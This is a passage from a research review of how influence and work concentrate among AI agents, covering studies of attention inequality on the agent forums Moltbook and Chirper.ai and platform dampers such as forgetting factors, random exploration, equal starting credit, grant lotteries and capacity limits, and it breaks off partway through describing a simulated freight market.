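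Compounding alone doesn't protect an agent that starts out richer. If B starts with twice as much money as A and their growth rates don't change, A catches up after 38 rounds. If both grow at 10%, B stays exactly twice as rich. B can keep a lead over a better agent only if wealth also raises its growth rate, for example because B can buy a stronger model that A can't afford. This matches the urn models, where a head start can permanently shut out a better agent only if the exponent is above 1.

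The number of customers an agent can reach also limits its growth. Once it serves all of them, it gains nothing from more capacity. A platform can set a lower limit, as in a freight market described in a later section.

Nobody has yet shown agents compounding their own earnings in this way. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Anthropic let agents spend their profits on a better model. Diagon comes closest, but its market rules, rather than the agents, turned wealth into extra capacity.

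## Attention on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is an online forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It copies Reddit's layout, with topic communities, posts, threaded comments and votes. The site reserves posting and voting for agents, but people can read it. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.6 million registered agents, of which only 174,458 were active between January and March.

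In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could meet and what they could see. On Moltbook, thousands of agents with different owners, models and instructions choose what to read and whom to answer.

### How an agent gets attention

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program that wakes an agent on a timer. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traced how these instructions changed over the site's first 40 days. Agents checked in every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February. Upvoting became a step on the checklist only around 1 March. Over the 40 days, 54% of posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes.

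Moltbook's feed ranks posts by upvotes minus downvotes, so a few early upvotes move a post up to where more agents see it. Downvotes rarely push it back down, because agents cast only one for every 163 upvotes. Votes also add to the author's karma, a running total on its profile. Language models follow popularity counts in laboratory experiments, so this design should produce cumulative advantage.

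The number of comments on a post correlates with its upvotes at 0.32, while the post's length correlates with upvotes at only 0.06. Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which upvotes make a post more visible, visibility brings comments, and both bring more upvotes. But good posts could also attract both comments and upvotes without such a loop.

Moltbook limits how much agents can write. From 31 January, an agent could post at most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. From 8 February, new agents could make only three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The limit on new agents gives older accounts a small advantage.

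Zerhoudi and colleagues credit the newcomer limits with cutting new agents' first-day activity by 88%, but the limits can't be the whole explanation. Nearly all of the drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, even though the limit was 20. The average number of posts stayed at 3.6, above the supposed maximum of three. Many of the new accounts may have existed only to post, since automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens made up 64% of posts in the largest community.

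### How unequal the attention is

Published Gini coefficients for Moltbook range from about 0.6 to 0.99, largely because researchers counted different things. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) measured how much agents wrote in the first three and a half days. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they wrote in five communities that exist on both Moltbook and Reddit, such as philosophy and trading. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) also counted upvotes, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) looked at who received comments and replies.

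| Study | Period in 2026 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | Posts and comments written | Gini 0.84 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 27 January–9 February | Posts and comments written | Gini 0.84 (Reddit: 0.47) |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | Posts written | Gini 0.60 |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | Upvotes received | Gini 0.99 (0.79 without the top 1%) |
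| Hou and Ji | Launch to 2 February | Comments and replies received | Top 10% received nearly half |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | Upvotes received | Top 1% received 44% |

How much an agent writes measures its effort, not its influence. In Holtz's data, the average agent replied to 11.7 others and received replies from 11.7 others. These averages must be equal because every reply has a sender and a recipient. But the median agent replied to one other agent and received replies from six. A few very active agents wrote most of the replies and addressed them to many different agents, so attention was more evenly distributed than activity.

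Moltbook and Reddit also differ in how much their members write. The busiest agent in the five Moltbook communities wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, compared with 216 for the busiest Reddit user. A gap is expected, since software can write around the clock. The 63% of Reddit users who wrote exactly once are equal on this measure, which keeps Reddit's coefficient low.

Upvotes are a closer measure of influence, and in the data of Price and colleagues, the top 1% of accounts received 97% of them. One post had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts in the data had posted or commented. Most of those votes must therefore have come from accounts that never wrote anything or from scripts that voted repeatedly. The figure of 0.79, which excludes the top 1%, is probably a better guide to how agents divided their attention.

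Hou and Ji call the inequality they found extreme, but they compare it with perfect equality, not with inequality among people. Their network has about nine links per agent. For a network with that many links, Barabási and Albert's model, in which agents gain links in exact proportion to the links they already have, predicts that the top 10% of agents would receive about 55% of incoming links. Comments and replies on Moltbook were therefore divided no more unequally than this simple model predicts.

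### Whether the same agents stayed on top

Entrenchment requires the same agents to keep their share over time, which none of these figures shows. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting leaders between the launch and 8 February. For each day, they built a network in which every comment or reply is a link from its writer to the agent it answers. They scored the agents with PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages. An agent scores highly if many others respond to it, especially if those others also have high scores.

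Li and colleagues ranked the agents by score each day and counted those above the largest gap between neighbouring scores as leaders. Each day had fewer than ten leaders, and their identities changed from day to day. The top ten agents' combined share of PageRank also fell sharply after the first few days. The researchers concluded that influence on Moltbook was transient and that no lasting core had formed.

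The gap rule can exaggerate turnover. Suppose the top three agents score 30, 28 and 12 on Monday, and 30, 20 and 12 on Tuesday. The largest gap comes after the second agent on Monday but after the first on Tuesday, so the second agent stops being a leader without losing second place. The rule also yields at least one leader every day, even if the top scores hardly differ and their order is due to chance. Counting how many of one day's top 100 agents were still in the top 100 a week later would avoid both problems.

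The falling share of the top ten is also weak evidence, because the daily network grew from 19 agents on 28 January to 23,262 on 4 February. In the growing-network models, the oldest hubs keep their rank while their share shrinks as newcomers attract links of their own.

Comments were also spread so thinly that frequent changes of leader are unsurprising. The agent that received the most comments got 4,462, or about 0.2% of the total, and the top ten together received less than 2%, so one popular post could put an agent in the lead for a day. Upvotes were much more concentrated, so lasting leaders might be easier to find by upvotes. But Moltbook publishes only each post's current total, so researchers would have to record the totals repeatedly to see which agents gained votes and when.

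Even this short record could have revealed an extreme form of entrenchment, with the same few agents leading every day, and the results count against that. But they can't rule out leaders emerging once growth slowed. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that 73,750 agents made their first post on 9 February, the day after the record ended. That is nearly twice the number that had posted during the whole record.

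A short record can also make positions look more permanent than they are. In a simulated town described in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.96 after two weeks but 0.75 after 26 weeks.

Another difficulty is that many agents stop posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, and 93% of them had stopped by the last two days of the 40-day period. A leading agent loses its place when its owner switches it off, even if no other agent was catching up. A fairer test would follow only agents that remained active and measure the quality of their posts independently.

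Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents for recommendations, such as the most influential users. Only 15 received comments, and only one of those received valid references to other accounts or posts. The researchers took this as a sign that agents had no shared view of who mattered. The lack of comments is weak evidence of this, because only 32% of all posts received any comment in the week after 5 February. The invalid recommendations are stronger evidence, since they suggest that agents knew little about one another's reputations.

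### Whether early accounts did better

Price and colleagues divided the agents that had posted into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent, and the next three averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. The first group's average was 884 times the last group's. Their medians were much closer, at 21 upvotes and 1.

Early agents had more time to collect upvotes, and these figures don't correct for that. An agent that joined on the first day had twelve days, while one that joined on the last day had a few hours. The extra time could explain much of the gap between the medians.

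But longer exposure can't explain why the average fell 51-fold between the first and second quarters and only about twofold between the second and third. If exposure alone had caused the first drop, the second group would have had to arrive within about six hours of the end, yet half of all agents arrived after that group. A few very popular accounts are a likelier cause. Each group had about 2,550 agents, so a single post with 886,840 upvotes would raise its group's average by about 350.

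Even a gap that remained after correcting for exposure would not prove cumulative advantage. Price and colleagues note that early owners may have been more skilled, that the site may have promoted their agents, and that early posts had less competition. The study's sample contains 20,040 posts, while Li and colleagues collected 290,251 from almost the same days. If the smaller sample favoured popular posts, its early accounts may not be typical.

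Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma predicted whether a post would receive comments or upvotes better than anything else they tested. Agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response to 96% of their posts, compared with 54% for all posts. This suggests that established agents benefit from their reputation, but the comparison is partly circular because popular posts add to their author's karma. Agents with popular posts would therefore have high karma even if no agent ever looked at karma. Measuring an author's karma before each post was published would remove this problem.

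Studies disagree on whether agents with more karma tend to have more followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and follower counts, and interprets it as agents preferring to follow those with a good record. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001. A few unusual accounts could explain the difference, since the agent with the most karma in their data had 235,000 points from only four posts. Even the higher correlation can't show whether karma led to followers or the reverse.

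Researchers could separate early arrival from exposure by comparing the upvotes each agent received in its first 24 hours. Comparing posts that old and new accounts published in the same hour would also control for changes in the number of readers. To test whether upvotes attract more upvotes, researchers could upvote randomly chosen new posts, as van de Rijt and colleagues did with reviews and petitions.

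### How much of the activity was human

The main objection to treating any of this as agent behaviour is that people drove much of it. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to separate those prompted by people from those agents made on their own. An agent that runs on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can tell it to post at any moment.

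The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 3.5 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 15.5 hours have the same average but give more than 1.5. Ning Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 27% fell in the autonomous range, 37% in the human range and 37% in between.

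After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 37% of all agents but 88% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart. This fits the idea that attentive owners were behind these agents.

But the shutdown may have distorted the measure. An agent that posted 20 times, exactly four hours apart except for one gap of 44 hours, would have a coefficient of about 1.4, which is in the human range. Unless the analysis excluded the shutdown gap, agents that posted both before and after it would look irregular even if they otherwise posted regularly, while agents that joined later would be unaffected. This could explain part of the difference between 88% and 37%.

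Irregular timing can also come from automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their data, many of which typically waited less than a minute between actions. They attribute this to scripts that post in bursts. A person may have written such a script, but nobody was prompting the agent post by post. The method is therefore better at identifying agents that weren't following the standard timer than at identifying human control.

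There is other evidence of manipulation. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Ning Li's data, often 12 seconds apart. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time, so one person could have cast many votes. Voters' identities aren't public, so outside researchers can't tell how many upvotes came from agents that had read the post.

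Suspicious accounts don't explain all of the concentration. Lu and colleagues flagged 66% of agents for signs of coordination, such as duplicated content and synchronised posting. Removing them lowered the Gini coefficient for agents' connections only from 0.86 to 0.78. But the remaining agents had human owners, who chose their instructions and could promote their posts elsewhere. An agent's popularity may therefore reflect its owner's efforts as much as other agents' choices.

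### Longer records and Chirper.ai

Studies with longer records confirm that attention stayed concentrated, but they do not track whether the same agents stayed in the lead. Lu and colleagues found that the weekly Gini coefficient for connections never fell below 0.59 over eight weeks. They also describe "progressive hub entrenchment", but they infer it from a decline in the size of discussions and did not check whether one week's hubs were still hubs the next.

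The longest record so far runs to 15 June and contains 13.5 million posts and comments. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, used it to study how original each agent's writing was. Among 30,076 regularly active agents, originality rankings were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.7 from one week to the next. Originality is different from influence, and owners of the more original agents said in interviews that they supplied new material when the writing became repetitive. But applying the same week-to-week comparison to comments received would show whether the leading agents stayed ahead after the early rush.

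Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents, avoids some of Moltbook's problems. Each agent starts with a written personality and a memory of its past actions, then decides when to post, reply or follow without further human involvement. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. As on Moltbook, a few agents had very many followers and most had few. But Chirper.ai agents followed each other back about as often as people do on human networks, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3% of links between Moltbook agents went both ways.

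Agents on Chirper.ai also seemed to influence one another's writing. The similarity between agents and those they followed grew about sixfold over a year, while their posts drifted away from their original personalities. Some of the increase in similarity may have happened because all agents' writing became more alike. On Moltbook, Li and colleagues found that agents' later posts moved no closer to the posts they had commented on, but they had less than two weeks of data, so slow changes like those on Chirper.ai would have been hard to detect.

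Hashemi and Macy did not examine whether the most followed agents stayed the same over time. Researchers could test this with the Chirper.ai dataset described in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which includes about 1.6 million follows and the time of each one. They could rank agents by the followers they gained each month and count how many leaders kept their place from one month to the next.

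## Decay and random choice as dampers

Karma on Moltbook is a running total, so an upvote from the site's first week counts as much as one from today. Two possible dampers are to give successes less weight as they age and to make some choices at random. They work much better together, because decay alone can leave one agent with all the influence and random choice alone acts very slowly.

### Letting old successes fade

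Suppose a platform multiplies every agent's record by a forgetting factor, *f* = 0.99, at each choice, then adds one point to the record of the agent chosen. That point shrinks to 0.37 after 100 more choices and to almost nothing after 1,000. The sum of all records approaches 1/(1 − *f*), here 100, so the records in effect reflect about the last 100 choices.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) rates traders in online markets using a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of earlier reports each time a new one arrives. A trader with *r* units of good feedback and *s* units of bad has an expected chance of (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2) of behaving well next time. In one example, a trader receives 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the bad reports cancel out the good ones only at the very end. With a factor of 0.9, they outweigh the good ones after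 the seventh bad report. The drawback is that, at this factor, a trader with only good reports can never score above 0.92.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, decays reputation so that old reputation does not give permanent authority. But it shrinks an agent's good and bad records by the same factor, so an idle agent keeps its score. An agent with 90 good marks and 10 bad ones scores 0.9, and it still scores 0.9 when decay has reduced them to 9 and 1. The decay only makes the score easier to change. One more bad mark lowers it to 0.89 before decay and to 0.82 after it.

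Decay can also apply to the agents themselves. Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2000), in *Evolution of reference networks with aging*, added ageing to Barabási and Albert's growing network. A new node is still more likely to link to nodes with many links, but the model divides each node's weight by its age raised to a power, the ageing exponent. With an exponent of 1, a node twice as old as another needs twice as many links to have the same chance of gaining a new one.

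Hubs survive slow ageing but are smaller. With an ageing exponent of 0.5, the equations give the first node about 25 links after 10,000 steps, compared with 100 without ageing. It then has about 4 times as many links as the node from step 100, instead of 10 times as many. When the exponent is above 1, hubs of the usual kind disappear. Newcomers mostly link to recent arrivals, and the network looks more like a chain.

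A platform for agents should probably not copy this rule, because it penalises old agents rather than old successes. An agent that had done excellent work for a year would lose customers just because of its age. A forgetting factor does not penalise such an agent as long as it keeps winning work.

### How decay alone can produce a monopoly

Decay makes influence less equal in the Pólya urn, where agents are chosen in proportion to their records. Suppose two identical agents, A and B, compete under a forgetting factor of 0.99, and A has 60% of the remembered choices. A's share rises to 60.4% if A gets the next choice and falls to 59.4% if B does. A has a 60% chance of being chosen, so its expected share remains exactly 60%.

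In the ordinary urn, which has no forgetting, one more choice after 10,000 moves a share by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the shares settle. With forgetting, a choice can still move a share by up to a full percentage point, however long the system has been running. Nothing pulls the shares back towards the middle, so they wander until one agent has a 100% share. The other agent's record then fades to nothing and it is never chosen again. A's chance of winning is its current share, 60%.

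A share that wanders in steps of about 1 − *f*, where *f* is the forgetting factor, needs on the order of 1/(1 − *f*)² choices to cross the whole range. That is about 100 choices when *f* is 0.9, 10,000 when it is 0.99 and a million when it is 0.999. Faster forgetting therefore brings the monopoly sooner. Tanaka's naming game also ended with a single label because its agents forgot old ones.

Decay does help a better agent that arrives late. In the earlier example, A has 1,000 consultations and B has one but is twice as attractive. Without forgetting, B catches up after about two million choices in total. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, A's past consultations count for at most 100. B then has about a 20% chance of fading away before it becomes established, but if it survives, it catches up after roughly 500 choices. Among equally attractive agents, the same decay can produce a permanent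 winner by chance.

All of this assumes a reinforcement exponent of 1. Below 1, an agent with a small share gets more than that share of new choices, which pulls the shares together. With an exponent of 0.5 and a forgetting factor of 0.99, the shares of two identical agents stay within about 5 points of equality most of the time, and a monopoly would take longer to form than any platform will exist. Researchers measured exponents of 0.07 to 0.16 for claims in problem-solving teams, well within this safe range. The exponent could be much higher on a platform that displays job counts.

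### Adding random choice

The exploration rate, *e*, is the share of choices made at random, whatever the candidates' records. With two agents, if A has a share *p* of the remembered choices, its chance of getting the next one is

(1 − *e*) × *p* + *e*/2.

When A is ahead, its chance of being chosen next is slightly less than its current share *p*, so its share tends to fall. Exploration pulls the shares together, while forgetting lets chance push them apart. The outcome depends on the ratio of exploration to forgetting, *e*/(1 − *f*).

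For two identical agents and small rates, A's share over time follows a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to this ratio. If the ratio is below 1, the share is usually near 0 or 100%. If it is 1, every share is equally likely. If it is well above 1, the share stays near 50%. The table shows how often one agent holds more than 90% of the remembered choices.

| Exploration rate | *f* = 0.95 (remembers about 20 choices) | *f* = 0.99 (about 100) | *f* = 0.999 (about 1,000) |
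|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% of the time | 81% | 20% |
| 1% | 67% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The faster agents forget, the more often they have to explore to keep the same balance. If a designer cuts the memory from 1,000 choices to 100, the agents have to explore ten times as often.

Even a little exploration prevents a permanent monopoly, because an agent with no record will eventually be chosen at random and may build on that choice. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.1%, however, one of two agents typically dominates for roughly 100,000 choices before the other takes over. Measured concentration would therefore be high nearly all the time, and measured turnover would depend on how long the observer watched.

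Larger groups need more exploration because each agent gets a smaller part of the random choices. With ten identical agents and a forgetting factor of 0.99, an exploration rate of 5% makes the shares at any moment as unequal as those in a Pólya urn where every agent starts with one consultation. The top agent in that urn holds a 29% share on average, but with forgetting and exploration, different agents hold the top position over time.

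Without forgetting, random choice narrows the gap between two identical agents very slowly. If 10% of choices are random, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many choices as the system has already made, because the other 90% still depend on the old record. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, halving it takes about 700 choices.

### Equal starting credit

A simpler damper is to give every agent the same credit before the first choice. In a Pólya urn where two identical agents start with one unit each, the first choice raises the chosen agent's share from 50% to 67%. If they start with 30 units each, it raises that share to only 50.8%. The standard deviation of the final shares drops from 29 percentage points to 6.

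The credit also makes real differences between agents slower to show in their shares. If B is twice as attractive as A, it takes about 18 choices for B to reach an 80% share when both start with one unit, and about 540 when both start with 30. A platform that expects large differences between agents should use less credit than one that expects small differences.

Under decay, the starting credit fades like all other credit, unless the platform exempts it. A permanent credit has the same effect as making some choices at random. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, one permanent unit for each of two agents is equivalent to making 2% of choices at random. *Internet 3.0* (2025), a proposal for ranking agents across the web, gives recent interactions more weight and also adds a baseline for every agent. The baseline can be equal for all agents or reflect outside evidence such as benchmarks and certificates.

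*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving each user the same initial amount of a virtual currency, which the users' agents would spend bidding for shared resources such as computing power and proprietary data. This aims to give agents equal purchasing and negotiating power even though their capabilities differ. The idea builds on an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed as a model of distributive justice.

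Equal money would stop rich users from buying an early lead for their agents, but it wouldn't weaken the feedback afterwards. In Diagon, work became more concentrated even though all the agents started with the same money. An equal budget also doesn't make up for a weaker negotiator, as Anthropic's employees found when Haiku traded for them. The credit protects the urn from early luck because it is large compared with the first few successes, so an equal allowance that an agent can double with one good deal would give very little protection.

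### Random promotion in rankings

The best-known proposal for randomising a ranking comes from web search. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) argued in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* that search engines entrench popular pages, because users mostly click on the top results and a new page can't become popular until people see it. They proposed moving a few unvisited pages up the list.

They tested this on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers over 45 days. Each visitor saw 1,000 items and could vote them funny or not. For one group, the site ranked the items by funny votes. For the other, it also ranked them by funny votes but inserted all the unseen items in random order from position 21 down. Every item expired after at most 30 days and was replaced by an equally funny one with no votes, so there were always good new items to discover. Over the last 15 days, the share of votes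 that were funny was about 60% higher in the group whose rankings included the random insertions.

This is direct evidence that promoting unseen items can improve what people find. But each ranking had only one group, and Music Lab later showed that groups under identical rules can end up with quite different hits, so some of the 60% may be luck.

The test also didn't include the method that Pandey and colleagues recommend, which is to fill about 10% of places with unseen pages, starting from the first or second position. Their advice comes from simulations of a community with 10,000 pages and 1,000 users, in which promoting only unseen pages worked better than promoting pages at random, since most random promotions went to pages that users already knew. A small amount of promotion gave most of the benefit, and larger amounts pushed good pages down to make room for untested ones, most of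 which were poor. When every page already received plenty of visits, randomising the ranking was unnecessary.

For an agent marketplace, this suggests giving randomly assigned jobs to agents with no record rather than spreading them across all agents, because an agent with 500 completed jobs already has a record that shows what it can do.

In *Taming the Matthew Effect in Online Markets with Social Influence*, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck (2017) proposed splitting a market into separate worlds. Each world adds random noise to the products' quality scores, ranks the products by the result and keeps its own popularity counts. Customers enter a world at random. Over time, a single product dominates each world, but the dominant product differs between worlds, so several good products share the overall market.

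The evidence for this method comes from theory and simulations. Using settings from Music Lab, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck simulated three top products with nearly equal quality scores of 0.8, 0.795 and 0.79. The method reduced their measure of inequality among the three, which ranges from 0 to 1.41, from about 1 to about 0.45. They calculate that it would reduce purchases by about 0.6% in the long run with these numbers, since even customers who end up with the third-best product get one almost as good as the best.

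Splitting the market reduces concentration but not entrenchment. In each world, one product still becomes and stays dominant, and a better newcomer faces ten incumbents instead of one. The method also needs quality scores, which a platform may not have for new agents.

In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) asked 1,621 people to pick one of ten science stories, read it and decide whether to recommend it. The experiment presented the stories in four ways, with four separate worlds for each.

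| Order of the stories | Earlier recommendations visible? | Gini coefficient | Top story's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 0.57 | 50% |
| By quality | Yes | 0.52 | 35% |
| By quality | No | 0.45 | 27% |
| Random | No | 0.35 | 19% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of order, because participants saw no recommendations in either. Shuffling reduced the top story's share from 27% to 19%. The experiment did not combine shuffling with visible counts, so it does not show how much shuffling helps when feedback is present.

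The experiment also suggests an alternative to randomness, which is to rank stories by quality, meaning the fraction of a story's readers who recommended it. When stories were ranked by popularity, the four worlds produced four different winners, two of them mediocre. When they were ranked by quality with the counts visible, two stories of similar quality took first place in all four worlds. But Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality by pooling data from all 16 worlds. An ordinary platform has only one world, and a new agent in it has no readers yet.

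### Lotteries for research money

Some research funders have used random choice to award grants. Many of them first check which applications are good enough, then draw lots among those that pass. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants this way since 2022. About 60% of applications enter the draw.

In 2025, the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* reported the trial's first three years of results. The number of applicants rose by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied. The share of awards held outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, including those to independent researchers,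 rose only from 85% to 87%. The lottery could do little to reduce the leading universities' share of these awards, which was already small.

In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied a German funding programme for university teaching that draws lots before the review. In 2024 the programme drew 500 of 5,792 eligible short applications. Those applicants could then write full proposals, and reviewers chose 152 for funding. Women received about 47% of the awards in the two lottery years, compared with 38% the year before, when the programme worked on a first-come, first-served basis. That rule gave fast applicants the same kind of advantage that fast sellers had in Magentic Marketplace. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only three rounds and the differences narrowly reached statistical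 significance.

The German lottery also saved work. Luebber and colleagues estimate that applying, reviewing and administering cost €4.2 million in 2024, 68% less than the €13.1 million they estimate for a conventional review without a lottery. The higher estimate is based partly on how likely applicants said they would have been to submit a full proposal. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to draw ten of a thousand candidates at random and test only those.

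Neither study measured whether the same researchers kept winning, so neither shows that a lottery reduces entrenchment. A single draw might not, because Bol and colleagues found that researchers who narrowly won an early grant were far more likely to win a later one. If a lottery decides the early grants and reviewers decide the later ones, the lucky winners may have the same advantage. The lottery makes the first success fairer but doesn't weaken its link to the next one. To work as a damper, random choice has to continue in later rounds.

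*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a lottery among all applications above a threshold can fund a weak proposal and reject a clearly better one.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, estimated how much a lottery loses by ignoring review scores, using 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have picked work that later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers drawn at random. With 1% more places, the difference was 10.7 points. The comparison puts lotteries at a disadvantage, because funders normally exclude weak applications before the draw, while Wang's lottery included every rejected paper. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since they come partly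 from cumulative advantage. Still, the reviewers' scores contained information that a lottery doesn't use.

### When language models choose whom to ask

Language models seem to explore too little if a designer leaves the choice to them. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegated tasks to either of two peers over 50 rounds and could learn from the results which one was better. In most of the 30 runs, the model settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and this was often the worse peer.

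A simple rule called upper confidence bound (UCB) did better in the same test. It scores each candidate by its average result so far plus a bonus that is larger for candidates with few trials, then picks the highest score. It mostly chose the better peer but kept checking the other. The models had the same information, so their weaker results came from not checking regularly. Randomness in a model's wording is unlikely to fix this, since changing the temperature barely affected unpredictability in the song experiment. *DRF* (2025), a framework for choosing agents by reputation, uses UCB to find good agents when none has a record yet.

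Routers, programs that choose which language model handles a request, have begun to combine exploration with forgetting. *Ballad* (2026) describes a router for a system in which several models take turns improving an algorithm. A model that is useful early on may stop finding improvements later, so one version of the router uses only results from the last *W* rounds and must retry any model not used in that period. The window length therefore controls both forgetting and exploration. With five models and a window of 50 rounds, the four less favoured models together get at least about 8% of the work, and halving the window doubles that minimum.

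*ParetoBandit* (2026) uses a forgetting factor and adds a bonus for models that have been idle. Without forgetting, the router might need hundreds or thousands of new results to overturn an outdated estimate. The bonus has a cap because it would otherwise grow until the router had to call expensive models regardless of budget. The design sets the forgetting and exploration rates together, as the urn calculation implies it should.

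These routers score models on the results of their work. In the urn, by contrast, being chosen counts as a success, so a lucky choice makes further choices more likely. A router that works well is therefore good evidence that forgetting helps when models change, but weaker evidence that it would help on a platform where agents follow each other's choices.

*Selection as Power* (2026) is closer to the urn model. It tracks the share of selections that go to a system's most popular agent when past selections reinforce later ones. Without limits on how far the selection probabilities could move, that share climbed towards 100%, and it climbed faster when each new result counted for more. With limits, the share still rose but levelled off below 100%. A version without learning kept the shares low and flat, but it never identified which agents were good.

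### What forgetting and exploration cost

Random choice sends some jobs to worse agents. Suppose the best of ten agents succeeds at 90% of its jobs and the others at 80%. If a platform assigns 10% of jobs at random and the rest to the best agent, the weaker nine get 9% of all jobs, which lowers the overall success rate by 0.9 percentage points. That loss is worth accepting if a better agent might turn up, but it brings no benefit if the ten never change. The harm is greater where a single failure is serious, for example when agents handle payments. In such cases, a platform could limit random choice to test jobs whose results nobody uses.

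Exploration is also slow to identify a good newcomer. At the same rate, each agent gets one random job in every 100 choices. Measuring an 80% success rate to within about 5 percentage points takes about 64 jobs, so a newcomer that depended on random jobs would wait about 6,400 choices to be assessed fairly. If all the random jobs went to the newcomer, as Pandey and colleagues' approach implies, it would wait about 640.

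Decay discards true information about quality. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 applied to each agent's own results, an estimated success rate of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points, no matter how many jobs the agent has done. Without forgetting, the margin would be 0.4 points after 10,000 jobs. A platform that forgets this quickly can't reliably distinguish an agent that succeeds 82% of the time from one that succeeds 80%, and it will keep switching between them.

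Whether old results are worth keeping depends on how often agents change. A record from before a developer replaced an agent's language model may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves now, while one from last year may still be accurate if nothing has changed. A platform that knew about each replacement could discount only the results from before it. But the developer of a badly rated agent could then easily clear its record by replacing the model.

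## Caps, capacity limits and split identities

A cap sets a maximum on the votes, messages or jobs that one agent can receive. Unlike decay and random choice, it doesn't change how agents are chosen.

A cap is a rule that limits how much work an agent may take on, even if it could handle more. A capacity limit arises without a rule because an agent eventually runs out of computing power. A congestion price rises with demand, so customers decide whether a popular agent is still worth the money.

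Each of these sends some work to less popular agents, but the same agents can stay in the lead, as in the earlier example of a cap on consultations.

### A freight market with two feedbacks

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a shipping market with capacity limits and congestion prices. In each run, 50 language-model agents acted for shippers (companies with goods to send) and chose among 20 carriers over 30 days. The carriers were simple programs with fixed rules. The agents made about 190,000 choices over 126 runs, and another 100 runs used simple formulas in place of the agents.

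Each day, every shipper had one load of 5 to 30 tons. Its agent saw the carriers' prices, customer ratings, numbers of reviews and daily capacities, and ranked three carriers. The platform offered the load to the first choice, then to the second and third if the earlier ones were full. If all three were full, the load stayed behind and the shipper paid a delay cost. Together, the carriers could handle 1.3 times the expected demand, or about 52 tons each per day, which is roughly three loads.

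Prices followed demand. A carrier's demand pressure is the weight of all the loads offered to it that day, including those it rejected, divided by its capacity. Its next price is

old price × (1 + 0.1 × (pressure − 1)),

within a floor just above its costs and a fixed ceiling. A carrier with room for 50 tons and requests for 150 has a pressure of 3, so it raises its price by 20%. With requests for only 25 tons, it would cut its price by 5%.

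Each carrier also had a hidden reliability between 0.3 and 0.9, its chance of getting a positive review after a delivery. Its rating was the fraction of its reviews that were positive. In one of the simulated markets, a few carriers started with up to 180 reviews and four started with none.

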